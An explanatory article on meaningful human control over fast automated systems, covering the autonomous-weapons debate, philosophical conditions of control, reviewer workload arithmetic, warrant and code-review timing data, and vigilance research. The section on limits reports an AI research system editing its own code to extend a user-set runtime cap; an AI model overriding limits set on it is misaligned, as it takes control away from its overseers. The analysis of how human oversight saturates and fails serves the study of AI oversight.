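# Meaningful human control over rapid automated actions

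## What meaningful human control means

Meaningful human control is control over an automated system by a person who has the knowledge, time and power to change what the system does, and who can fairly be held responsible for it. The phrase comes from the diplomatic debate over autonomous weapons. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied the idea to cars, hiring software and AI agents. In each field, the machine may act faster than a person can follow.

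Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a company's billing software fails its tests, and to fix it. Over the next hour the agent issues several hundred commands to list folders, open files, rewrite a function, install a library, delete some temporary data and rerun the tests. Before each command, it waits for the programmer to click "allow" or "deny". Reading every command properly would take the programmer nearly the whole hour, but clicking without reading would provide no real oversight. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh (2026) for the research institute Data & Society, describes how agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action, while users who see or control too little supervise in name only.

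### Basic terms

An *action* is one step by which an automated system changes or reads something outside itself, such as a command, a payment order or a file edit. An *AI agent* is a language-model system that pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself. Passi and Singh divide such a system into a model, which turns the user's goal into a plan, and an action layer, the tools and connections that carry out the plan. The user therefore delegates decisions as well as work. For example, a programmer may leave the agent to choose which library to install or which data to delete.

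The *reviewer* is the person whose job is to judge the system's actions, whether a user, an employee or an outside auditor. The *unit of review* is whatever the reviewer accepts or rejects in one decision. In the billing example it is a single command, but it could also be the agent's plan for the whole repair, a batch of twenty edits, a sample of the commands, or the finished repair. A *bundle* is a group of actions that one decision covers.

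A person can review an automated action before, during or after it. Under *prior approval*, which older writing calls "in the loop", an action waits until a person allows it. Under *live monitoring*, or "on the loop", the system acts without waiting while a person watches and can stop it. *Later review* takes place after the actions have had their effect. The older labels describe a person's place in the process but not what the person knows or can do, which is why Passi and Singh call the human in the loop a shallow picture of oversight.

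They also count it as oversight when a user sets the agent's permissions, budget and instructions before it starts, which they call steering. Nobody judges an action at that stage, but steering can still prevent harm, for example by blocking access to a folder so that the agent cannot damage its contents. Much of the debate about control is about how far steering can replace judgment once the agent is running.

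### Control over "individual attacks"

Article 36, a British group that works on law and policy to prevent harm from weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the weapons debate in April 2013. The UK government had assured Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human authorisation, as only a small technical step, and had argued that this could be lawful. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 tried to spell out what the government's assurance would have to mean.

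The group observed that someone always sets certain parameters of a weapon's mission, but "that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". It asked for human control over individual attacks and set three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the likely effects, and why a particular object is being treated as a target. Second, a person has to start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

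What counts as one attack was already unclear. Article 36 accepted that a single attack might include several target objects, but held that control would stop being meaningful once a system carried out multiple attacks that each required timely thought about target, context and effects. So the original demand went beyond approval of a mission but did not require approval of every shot. Article 36 (2016) listed timely human judgment and the potential for timely intervention among the key elements of control. These elements settle when a person should judge, but not how much one judgment may cover.

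Others in the debate disagreed about what people must control. Roff and Moyes (2016) asked whether the control should be over the technology itself or the wider situation of its use. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* argued that people should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". A participant who looked back on the debate for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law took a broader view, arguing that the earliest version of the concept never required physical control over a weapon and that human control includes the processes and doctrines people build around the conduct of war.

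Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tested the phrase against weapons already in use. They imagine a commander who sends a squad into a building. Meaningful control could lie with the senior officer who wrote the rules of engagement, the local commander who authorized the mission, or each soldier who fires. All three decisions matter, though the soldier may have only a fraction of a second to make his. They also consider the defensive systems that at least 30 countries keep against incoming missiles, rockets and planes. People set the rules for these systems, switch them on, and watch so that they can switch them off, but they don't approve each target because there may not be time.

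Horowitz and Scharre conclude that a usable definition has to cover such cases. Their definition requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they know enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the use is lawful, and that designers, testers and trainers have made the weapon controllable. Under this definition, a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on does not have meaningful control over it.

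However, long acceptance of a weapon shows that it would be hard to persuade states to ban it, but it doesn't show that operators control the weapon well. Horowitz and Scharre themselves cite the American Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003 and killed the crews.

Even when a person must press a button for every attack, that person may exercise less judgment than it seems. The researcher Merel Ekelhof, who drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, described a routine bombing mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. An F-16 pilot has orders to strike a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, he receives a package with the target's description and coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage and a recommended weapon. He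 flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. The bomb's computer suggests when to release it, he presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. He will probably never see the target, and he never gathers intelligence about it or analyzes the law.

A single human action starts this attack, but intelligence staff, legal advisers and commanders made most of the judgments earlier. In her ICRC post, Ekelhof calls this arrangement distributed control and denies that there is a single ultimate decision. She argues there, and again in her later article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in such operations. Her pilot is much like a programmer who allows a command because the plan looked sound an hour ago.

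### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors when he knows he should help someone in the street does not meet the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing does not meet the second. The paper treats an autonomous machine as part of the mechanism through which people act and applies both requirements to it.

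The first condition becomes *tracking*. A system under meaningful human control must be demonstrably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software stand between the person and the effect. The test for this uses conditionals borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If there were children at the target, the system would register children; if there were none, it would not. And if the commander's reasons changed as a result, the system's behavior would change too.

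Good results so far do not establish tracking. For example, an image classifier was very successful at telling wolves from huskies because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. In the billing example, tracking means that the agent would have left the temporary folder alone if the folder had held the only copy of last month's invoices.

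The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame or praise them for those effects. (Tracing is unrelated to a *trace*, the record of an agent's steps.) The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility goes back to his decision to drink.

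The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose the programmers know exactly where a weapon fails but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. No one then satisfies the condition, even though the group as a whole has the understanding it requires.

Neither condition requires a human decision on each action. Tracking depends on how a system would behave across a range of situations, including many that never arise, so a person clicking "allow" does little to establish it, and design and testing do more. Tracing requires a person with the right understanding somewhere in the chain leading to the action, possibly well before it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a person can be in control without being close to the effect in space or time, and without being its proximate cause.

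However, they present the two conditions as necessary and do not claim that they are sufficient. Someone could accept both and still insist on a human decision before certain actions. The conditions are also hard to meet. They judged that a weapon of that time would not meet them if it could start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. Control in their sense also does not guarantee decent conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both conditions and be plainly guilty.

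### What the reviewer needs

Tracking and tracing describe a whole arrangement of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the person on duty. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms and take its main purpose to be the reduction of risk. On their definition an oversight person is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

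- *Causal power*: the person can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world. A broken stop button does not give anyone this power, and neither does an office that ignores objections by default.
- *Epistemic access*: the person has sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would do. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
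- *Self-control*: the person can decide for any available course and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles on a shift so dull that any normal mind would wander lacks it.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests at stake.

"On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight" argues that oversight is effective when the overseer has sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, suitable knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions for the role. It equates the first three conditions with moral responsibility, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The paper treats effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The question has legal weight because the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk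 systems.

The programmer in the billing example has causal power, because "deny" works, but may not have enough epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues note that a person with only seconds to react may not be able to learn enough, and that in extreme cases the option to intervene disappears before the person can use it. As actions get faster, a person can therefore lose epistemic access before losing causal power.

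Some experimental evidence suggests that people link the two. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. The finding concerns how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are. Intentions are harder to design for, although *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

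In the Data & Society report, Passi and Singh give their own list of four components, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behavior, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In the agent systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

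The two lists overlap a good deal. Knowledge and observation make up most of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Control and intervention are both forms of causal power, with control exercised largely before the run and intervention during or after it. The lists differ on the reviewer's alertness and motives, which Sterz and colleagues treat as separate conditions, while Passi and Singh ask the organization to supply time, training and authority. Neither list specifies the unit of review. Sterz and colleagues consider it helpful when a tool preselects which outputs a person should examine, so a reviewer could meet their definition of effective without ever seeing most of a system's decisions.

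### Whether control must reach every action

The case for judging each action has its clearest advocates among critics of autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro, whose position Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, holds that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Applied to automated systems in general, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person controls an action, in the sense that matters for responsibility, only by judging whether that action is acceptable.
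2. Whether it is acceptable depends on particular facts, such as who is standing near the target or what the folder contains.
3. Those facts change, and nobody can list all the relevant ones in advance.
4. A judgment made beforehand about a whole class of actions therefore misses facts that could make one of them wrong.
5. So control requires a person to judge each action at about the time it happens.

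The argument explains why the programmer's earlier approval of the plan seems a weak justification for deleting the invoices. At high speed, though, the requirement in step 5 can undermine the judgment that step 1 calls for. The more decisions a person has to make in an hour, the less time they have for each, and the programmer facing several hundred prompts ends up in the same position as the man with the light bulb. An advocate can reply that the machine should then run more slowly or stay switched off, which is more or less what the campaigners want for weapons. This reply is consistent, but following it would mean giving up most of the reason for using an agent, and the sacrifice would be the same for a command that lists a folder as for one that empties it.

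The rival view locates control in goals, limits and the power to stop. Roorda, again as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report him, argued that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control with nobody involved at the moment of attack, provided that commanders followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before deploying it. His reasoning generalizes too:

1. To control a system is to make its behavior depend on one's reasons, and this does not require causing each of its movements.
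2. A person can do that by setting the goal, limiting what the system can reach and for how long, and keeping the power to stop it.
3. A person who understands how the system behaves within those limits knows what range of effects to expect, and accepts responsibility for them by starting it.
4. So that person controls the actions within the limits without judging them one at a time.

Limits on a system's use can help keep it under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control on a road that keeps cyclists out. Yet they find Roorda's version unsatisfactory, and their objection concerns the third premise. A commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, its resistance to tampering, the staff's ability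 to shut it off at once and the operators' training. An official procedure can require commanders to understand all this without giving them the ability to do so.

AI agents may also try to change the limits set on them. Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Users could cap how long an experiment ran. When experiments exceeded the cap during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the time allowed instead of making the experiments faster. The cap should have been somewhere the agent could not edit, as defenders of the rival view will point out, but someone has to foresee that need. The power to stop the agent helps only if a person notices the edit before the damage is done.

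Both camps agree that a person who approves actions by reflex does not have meaningful control. They disagree about whether it is enough to know how a system behaves across a class of actions, or whether a person must also know about the specific action it is taking. The answer may well differ between a command that opens a file and one that deletes customer records. It also depends on how often limits on the system fail and how well a person judges the two-hundredth prompt of the hour, and neither camp provides those figures.

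## How many actions a person has time to judge

Whether one person can judge every action depends first of all on two rates. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, writes λ for the average rate at which items arrive and μ for the rate at which a reviewer can deal with them. The load on the reviewer is

ρ = λ/μ

Below 1, the reviewer keeps up on average. Once ρ reaches 1, the queue grows without limit.

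An agent that performs one action every five seconds performs 720 an hour. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each action can examine 120 an hour, or one in six, so the load is 6. If the agent doesn't wait for answers, 600 unreviewed actions pile up every hour. By the end of an eight-hour day there are 4,800, which would take another 40 hours to review.

Six reviewers could handle exactly 720 actions an hour, but they would still fall behind if the actions came at irregular intervals. A reviewer can't use a lull to read actions that haven't happened yet, whereas whatever a burst leaves over stays in the queue. So the reviewers need some slack, and the simplest model of a queue shows how much difference it makes. With one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary randomly around their average, the mean time from arrival to decision is

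W = 1/(μ − λ)

For the reviewer who handles 120 actions an hour, this gives:

| Arrivals per hour | Load | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.50 | 1 minute |
| 96 | 0.80 | 2.5 minutes |
| 108 | 0.90 | 5 minutes |
| 118 | 0.98 | 30 minutes |

At 108 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is idle for six minutes of each hour. A manager who used that time for ten more actions an hour would lengthen the average wait from five minutes to thirty.

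Requiring approval before each action prevents a backlog, because the agent can't submit more requests while it waits, but it can greatly slow the agent. Suppose the agent needs five seconds to produce each action and then waits 30 seconds for the reviewer's answer. It completes about 103 actions an hour instead of 720 and is idle for six-sevenths of the time, while the reviewer reads for 51 minutes of every hour.

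Sending only part of the work to a person lowers λ, but near full capacity, small differences in the size of that part have a large effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each system produced 300 results an hour for our reviewer, the load would be 0.98 for the first and 0.74 for the second. The mean time to a decision would be about 25 minutes for the first and two minutes for the second, a difference that a buyer comparing the systems on accuracy alone would not see.

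### One operator, several machines

Robotics researchers worked on a similar problem long before there were coding agents: how many robots can one person run at once? Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. This is its neglect time (NT). Their example is a simple robot that takes a compass direction from its user and drives until it meets a tree or a rock. The interaction time (IT) is what the user then needs to get it going again. The number of robots that one person can operate, the "fan-out", is

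FO = NT/IT + 1

The user can attend to NT/IT other robots while the first one runs by itself, and the "plus one" is that first robot. If a coding agent works for ten minutes between requests and each request takes two minutes to judge, one person can run six such agents. For the agent that asks every five seconds and needs 30 seconds of review, the formula gives 1.17, which in practice means one agent. The same paper on long-horizon agents cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Most of those systems seem to have a short neglect time, unless their steps are slow.

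Neglect time depends on the task, the user and the machine. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot's neglect time shrinks in a more cluttered world, and that a user who doesn't trust the robot will step in sooner. Slowing the robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it more capable. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect tolerance to work out what an operator could do in the time a robot leaves free. The effort of interacting with a robot is harder to observe because most of it is thinking, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured how many robots people could keep active and calculated the effort from that.

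The formula gives an ideal upper limit. With six agents in the example above, the operator is busy every second, and each agent has to need help exactly when the operator finishes with the previous one. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the user has to remember what each one was doing. So IT increases as the team grows, although the formula treats it as constant.

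Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting for its operator (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

They then measured the waits. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft on a mission to destroy air defenses. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each operator completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven such events and one with thirteen, in either order. The amount of computer help varied by operator, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

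Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in line behind another aircraft, but 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that anything was wrong. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits in the formula, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by 36% to 67%. The smallest drop came with the veto system, so operators missed things even with heavy automation. Operators whose software predicted busy periods and recommended changes became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. The percentages are rough because only three people used each type of software.

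This difference between queueing and noticing matters when choosing between prior approval and live monitoring for AI agents. When an agent stops to ask for approval, the request shows that it needs attention. Under live monitoring, nobody may realize that there is anything to judge, and a calculation based on λ and μ then leaves out the time taken to notice, which may be the largest delay.

By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations of an area survey in which the largest manageable team always equalled or exceeded the fan-out estimate. Its algorithm reorders the operator's tasks so that robots can get back to work sooner. A review tool could borrow the idea, but better ordering can reduce only the time tasks spend in the queue, which accounted for little of the delay that Cummings and Mitchell measured.

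They also cite several earlier studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. With 70% as a rule of thumb, one person could review the actions of four coding agents instead of six. To review 720 actions an hour at 30 seconds each, a company would need nine people instead of the six it would need if they were busy all the time.

### How long reviewers take

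The analysis so far assumes that μ is fixed for each reviewer, but a reviewer under pressure can read faster or stop reading. The best measurements of what people do under that pressure come from a court system.

American police generally need a warrant from a judge before they search a home. In Utah, an officer files a sworn statement through an electronic system that records when the judge opens it and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyzed 33,465 of these decisions from March 2017 to January 2020. The median review took three minutes and three seconds. About one approval in ten took less than a minute, including the clicks needed to issue the warrant. Judges approved over 93% of applications on first submission.

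Some of those affidavits were short and formulaic, especially requests for blood samples from suspected drunk drivers, but leaving them out raises the median approval time by only 21 seconds. An affidavit's word count was barely correlated with the time taken to approve it (0.069), although length mattered somewhat once the researchers controlled for other factors. Even a judge who read 650 words a minute, nearly three times the adult average, couldn't have finished many of the approved affidavits in the time recorded.

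A long queue does not explain the short reviews well. The whole state received between 27 and 42 applications a day, and each of its eight districts typically had one judge on call. On the busiest day, each judge would have had about five applications, which would take less than an hour at the average of nine minutes per review, a figure raised by a few very long reviews. The judges also had other urgent duties that week, such as arrest warrants and bail decisions, and applications can arrive late at night or close together, but the search warrants alone left time for longer reviews. The software did not create the habit either, since a 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings, which de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, found a median of two minutes and twelve seconds.

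Denials took a median of six minutes and 54 seconds, compared with two minutes and 50 seconds for approvals. In principle a denial could be quicker, because one missing element is enough to refuse a warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open an application expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Judges may also spend part of the extra time writing the reason for the denial. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how long a proper review should take, so the times can't show how many approvals were wrong.

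A court would plan for about 21 applications an hour if it set μ from its median approval time, but fewer than nine if it used denials. If reviewers already skim, their past speed will make almost any workload look manageable. The formula should therefore use the speed of a review careful enough to find a problem, which an organization has to measure separately.

### Seconds per target

Reports from recent wars describe much faster decisions, based on much weaker evidence. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. An unnamed intelligence source said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mostly to check that the target was male, and handled dozens of targets a day. The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants,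 that its information systems are tools for analysts, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

The 20-second figure therefore rests on anonymous testimony that the military disputes. If it is right, it resembles the Utah result in that the number of cases would not by itself have forced such short reviews. Sixty targets per officer, at 20 seconds each, take 20 minutes.

The numbers are larger in the American campaign against Iran in 2026. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) draws on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's account of the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI targeting platform. According to Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. She describes an army targeter who was skeptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept,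 accept, accept", with little information about why the machine had flagged each target.

Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds around the clock. But this is the system's capacity. Many people can work on its output at once, and most of that output may never lead to a strike. Giving each target five minutes of human attention would take about 417 hours a day, or 52 people on eight-hour shifts. An army could find that many people, but the throughput figure doesn't show whether it assigned them or whether five minutes is anywhere near enough.

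Strikes are closer to what a commander has to decide. *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* (Singh) cites Pentagon figures, reported by the Financial Times, that US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first four days. Jessica Dorsey, who studies military AI at Utrecht University, said the coalition against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria needed six months to hit about as many. She also cautioned that planners may have identified the targets in Iran long before, according to Mail.ru's *FT*, a Russian summary of the newspaper's reporting. An old target list would allow plenty of time for review, but only if someone goes back to it. One of the strikes hit a girls' school in Minab. A former senior defense official said that the building may have been on target lists for years and that someone should have flagged it. It is unclear whether AI played any part.

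The official position is that "humans make decisions", as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) found that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. Legal experts told Lyngaas that the speed raises new questions about when and how often a person must be involved. Critics put the worry more bluntly at a Washington hearing, which *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covered in September. None of these reports gives the time a person spent looking at each case, which the Utah system routinely recorded.

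### When the work triples

Software companies have better records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes and that colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code. A single pull request may therefore contain hundreds of an agent's actions.

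Output per active developer doubled, from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Because more people were contributing, the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The company let more code through without human review rather than letting an endless queue form, though changes did take longer from start to finish. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also got thinner. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

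Together, these figures suggest that the amount of careful review per person stayed nearly constant. Volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and 21% of pull requests received comments, so about 1.7 times as many received comments as before, from 1.5 times as many reviewers. The number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Comments are only a rough sign of care, since a reviewer can read closely and find nothing to say.

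As far as He and colleagues could measure, quality did not decline. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and they describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The lost human reviews may have been doing little, and the new automated reviewers may have caught some of what people used to catch. But the merge rate depends partly on the review process itself, so it is a poor measure of quality once approval gets easier. A revert happens only when someone discovers a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it, so slow damage, security holes and code that nobody understands can all leave the revert rate unchanged. He and colleagues claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality, at one company with unusually favorable conditions.

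Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organizations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate hardly changed after coding agents arrived. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Where people ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. The rate for this category was only about 50% in early 2024, before the agents arrived, so these contributors already worked with less review than others. The drop is still consistent with the idea that people run short of attention when they each direct many machines.

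*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this condition oversight saturation, in which agents produce more than people can review and the problem compounds as the number of agents grows. Ten agents that each send a person 20 actions an hour raise λ to 200, well above the 120 that the reviewer can handle. Adding agents is also likely to lower μ, because each action takes longer to judge. To decide whether one agent should delete a file, the reviewer may need to know that another agent is about to read it, and ten agents form 45 pairs that could interfere in this way.

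Reid and colleagues add that saturation can go unnoticed. The software company's headline number, merged pull requests, showed that output had doubled but not that a third of the code was now going in without human review. The people in charge would have had to count the unreviewed code separately.

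## What happens to judgment over many approvals

Utah's judges mostly had time for longer reviews, yet half of their decisions took about three minutes or less. Even a reviewer who uses all the available time may approve a dangerous command, either because they don't recognize the danger or because they have a faint doubt and decide it isn't worth stopping for. These two failures look the same in a log of approvals, but they have different causes and remedies.

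### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, measures the two failures separately. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell harmful items from harmless ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence of harm the person needs before rejecting an item. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

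In the standard model, each prompt leaves the reviewer with an impression of danger, which we can write as a number. For harmless prompts the numbers follow a bell curve centered on 0, and for dangerous prompts they follow one centered on a higher value, d′. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer denies any prompt whose number is above a threshold. This gives two rates: the catch rate H, the share of dangerous prompts that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless prompts that the reviewer stops by mistake. From these,

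d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A larger d′ means better discrimination. A criterion c of 0 means no leaning either way, and a positive c means a leaning towards approval.

Suppose 1,000 prompts include five dangerous ones, and the reviewer's sensitivity stays at d′ = 2 throughout.

| Criterion c | Dangerous prompts caught, of 5 | Harmless prompts denied, of 995 |
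|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 158 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 23 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The reviewers in the top and bottom rows are equally good at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, but the reviewer in the bottom row catches a fifth as many dangerous commands. Few programmers would put up with 158 needless refusals, so reviewers face steady pressure to approve more commands, as in the lower rows.

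Some of that movement may be reasonable. To keep total costs as low as possible, a reviewer should deny a prompt when the evidence for danger outweighs the evidence against it by more than

(harmless prompts / dangerous prompts) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here the first fraction is 199, so a criterion of 0 is right only if a missed danger does 199 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Wiping a production database is far worse than that. But the programmer feels every interruption, and may never have seen a database wiped.

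A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports both rates for a browser game in which people approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of the other players who caught every threat had blocked every command. Players missed about 12% of the obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that strayed outside the task, for example to read cloud passwords, so sensitivity also depends on the kind of threat.

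### Vigilance over a long watch

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people get worse at detecting signals over a long watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a dial for two hours. The pointer moved one step each second, but twelve times in each half hour it jumped two steps, and people had to press a key when they saw this. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later one. Researchers still argue over how much of such a decline comes from people becoming less able to distinguish signals and how much from their needing more evidence before they respond.

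*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, like Mackworth's double jump, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Mackworth's result therefore applies most directly to live monitoring, where a command can scroll past while the programmer's attention is elsewhere. Under prior approval, the command stays on the screen until the programmer decides. The programmer can still stop reading it halfway through, but that is a different lapse from missing a brief signal.

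### Rare dangers

Dangerous commands are also rare (one prompt in 200 in our example), and people miss rare things more often, even when they can look for as long as they like. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched artificial baggage images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

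Later experiments found the same effect with letters, mammograms and skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards, so expertise does not remove it.

There are at least two explanations for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as mainly a shift in the criterion. As targets become rarer, people demand more evidence before they report one, so misses rise while false alarms usually fall. People may also give up the search sooner.

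Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on attention. Sixty people looked for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. The group with rare targets missed more of them, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. However, the experimenters controlled only how often the target appeared, and they relied on people's own reports of mind wandering. The evidence that mind wandering caused the extra misses is therefore weaker than the evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

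Feedback may matter as well. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards, blood cells and matching unfamiliar faces in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only if they learned after each answer whether it was right. A programmer gets lopsided feedback, because nearly every approved command runs without visible harm, which looks like confirmation, while the damage from a wrong approval may stay hidden for weeks. This would probably push the criterion towards approval, but that is an inference from experiments with pictures.

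The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only attempt that improved detection inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare ones. It also raised false alarms. A shift in the criterion would produce both changes without any gain in sensitivity.

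### Deferring to the machine

Because reviewers of agent actions are judging a machine's proposals, they can also be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among the biases that hinder oversight of agents, along with anchoring, the tendency of people to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own.

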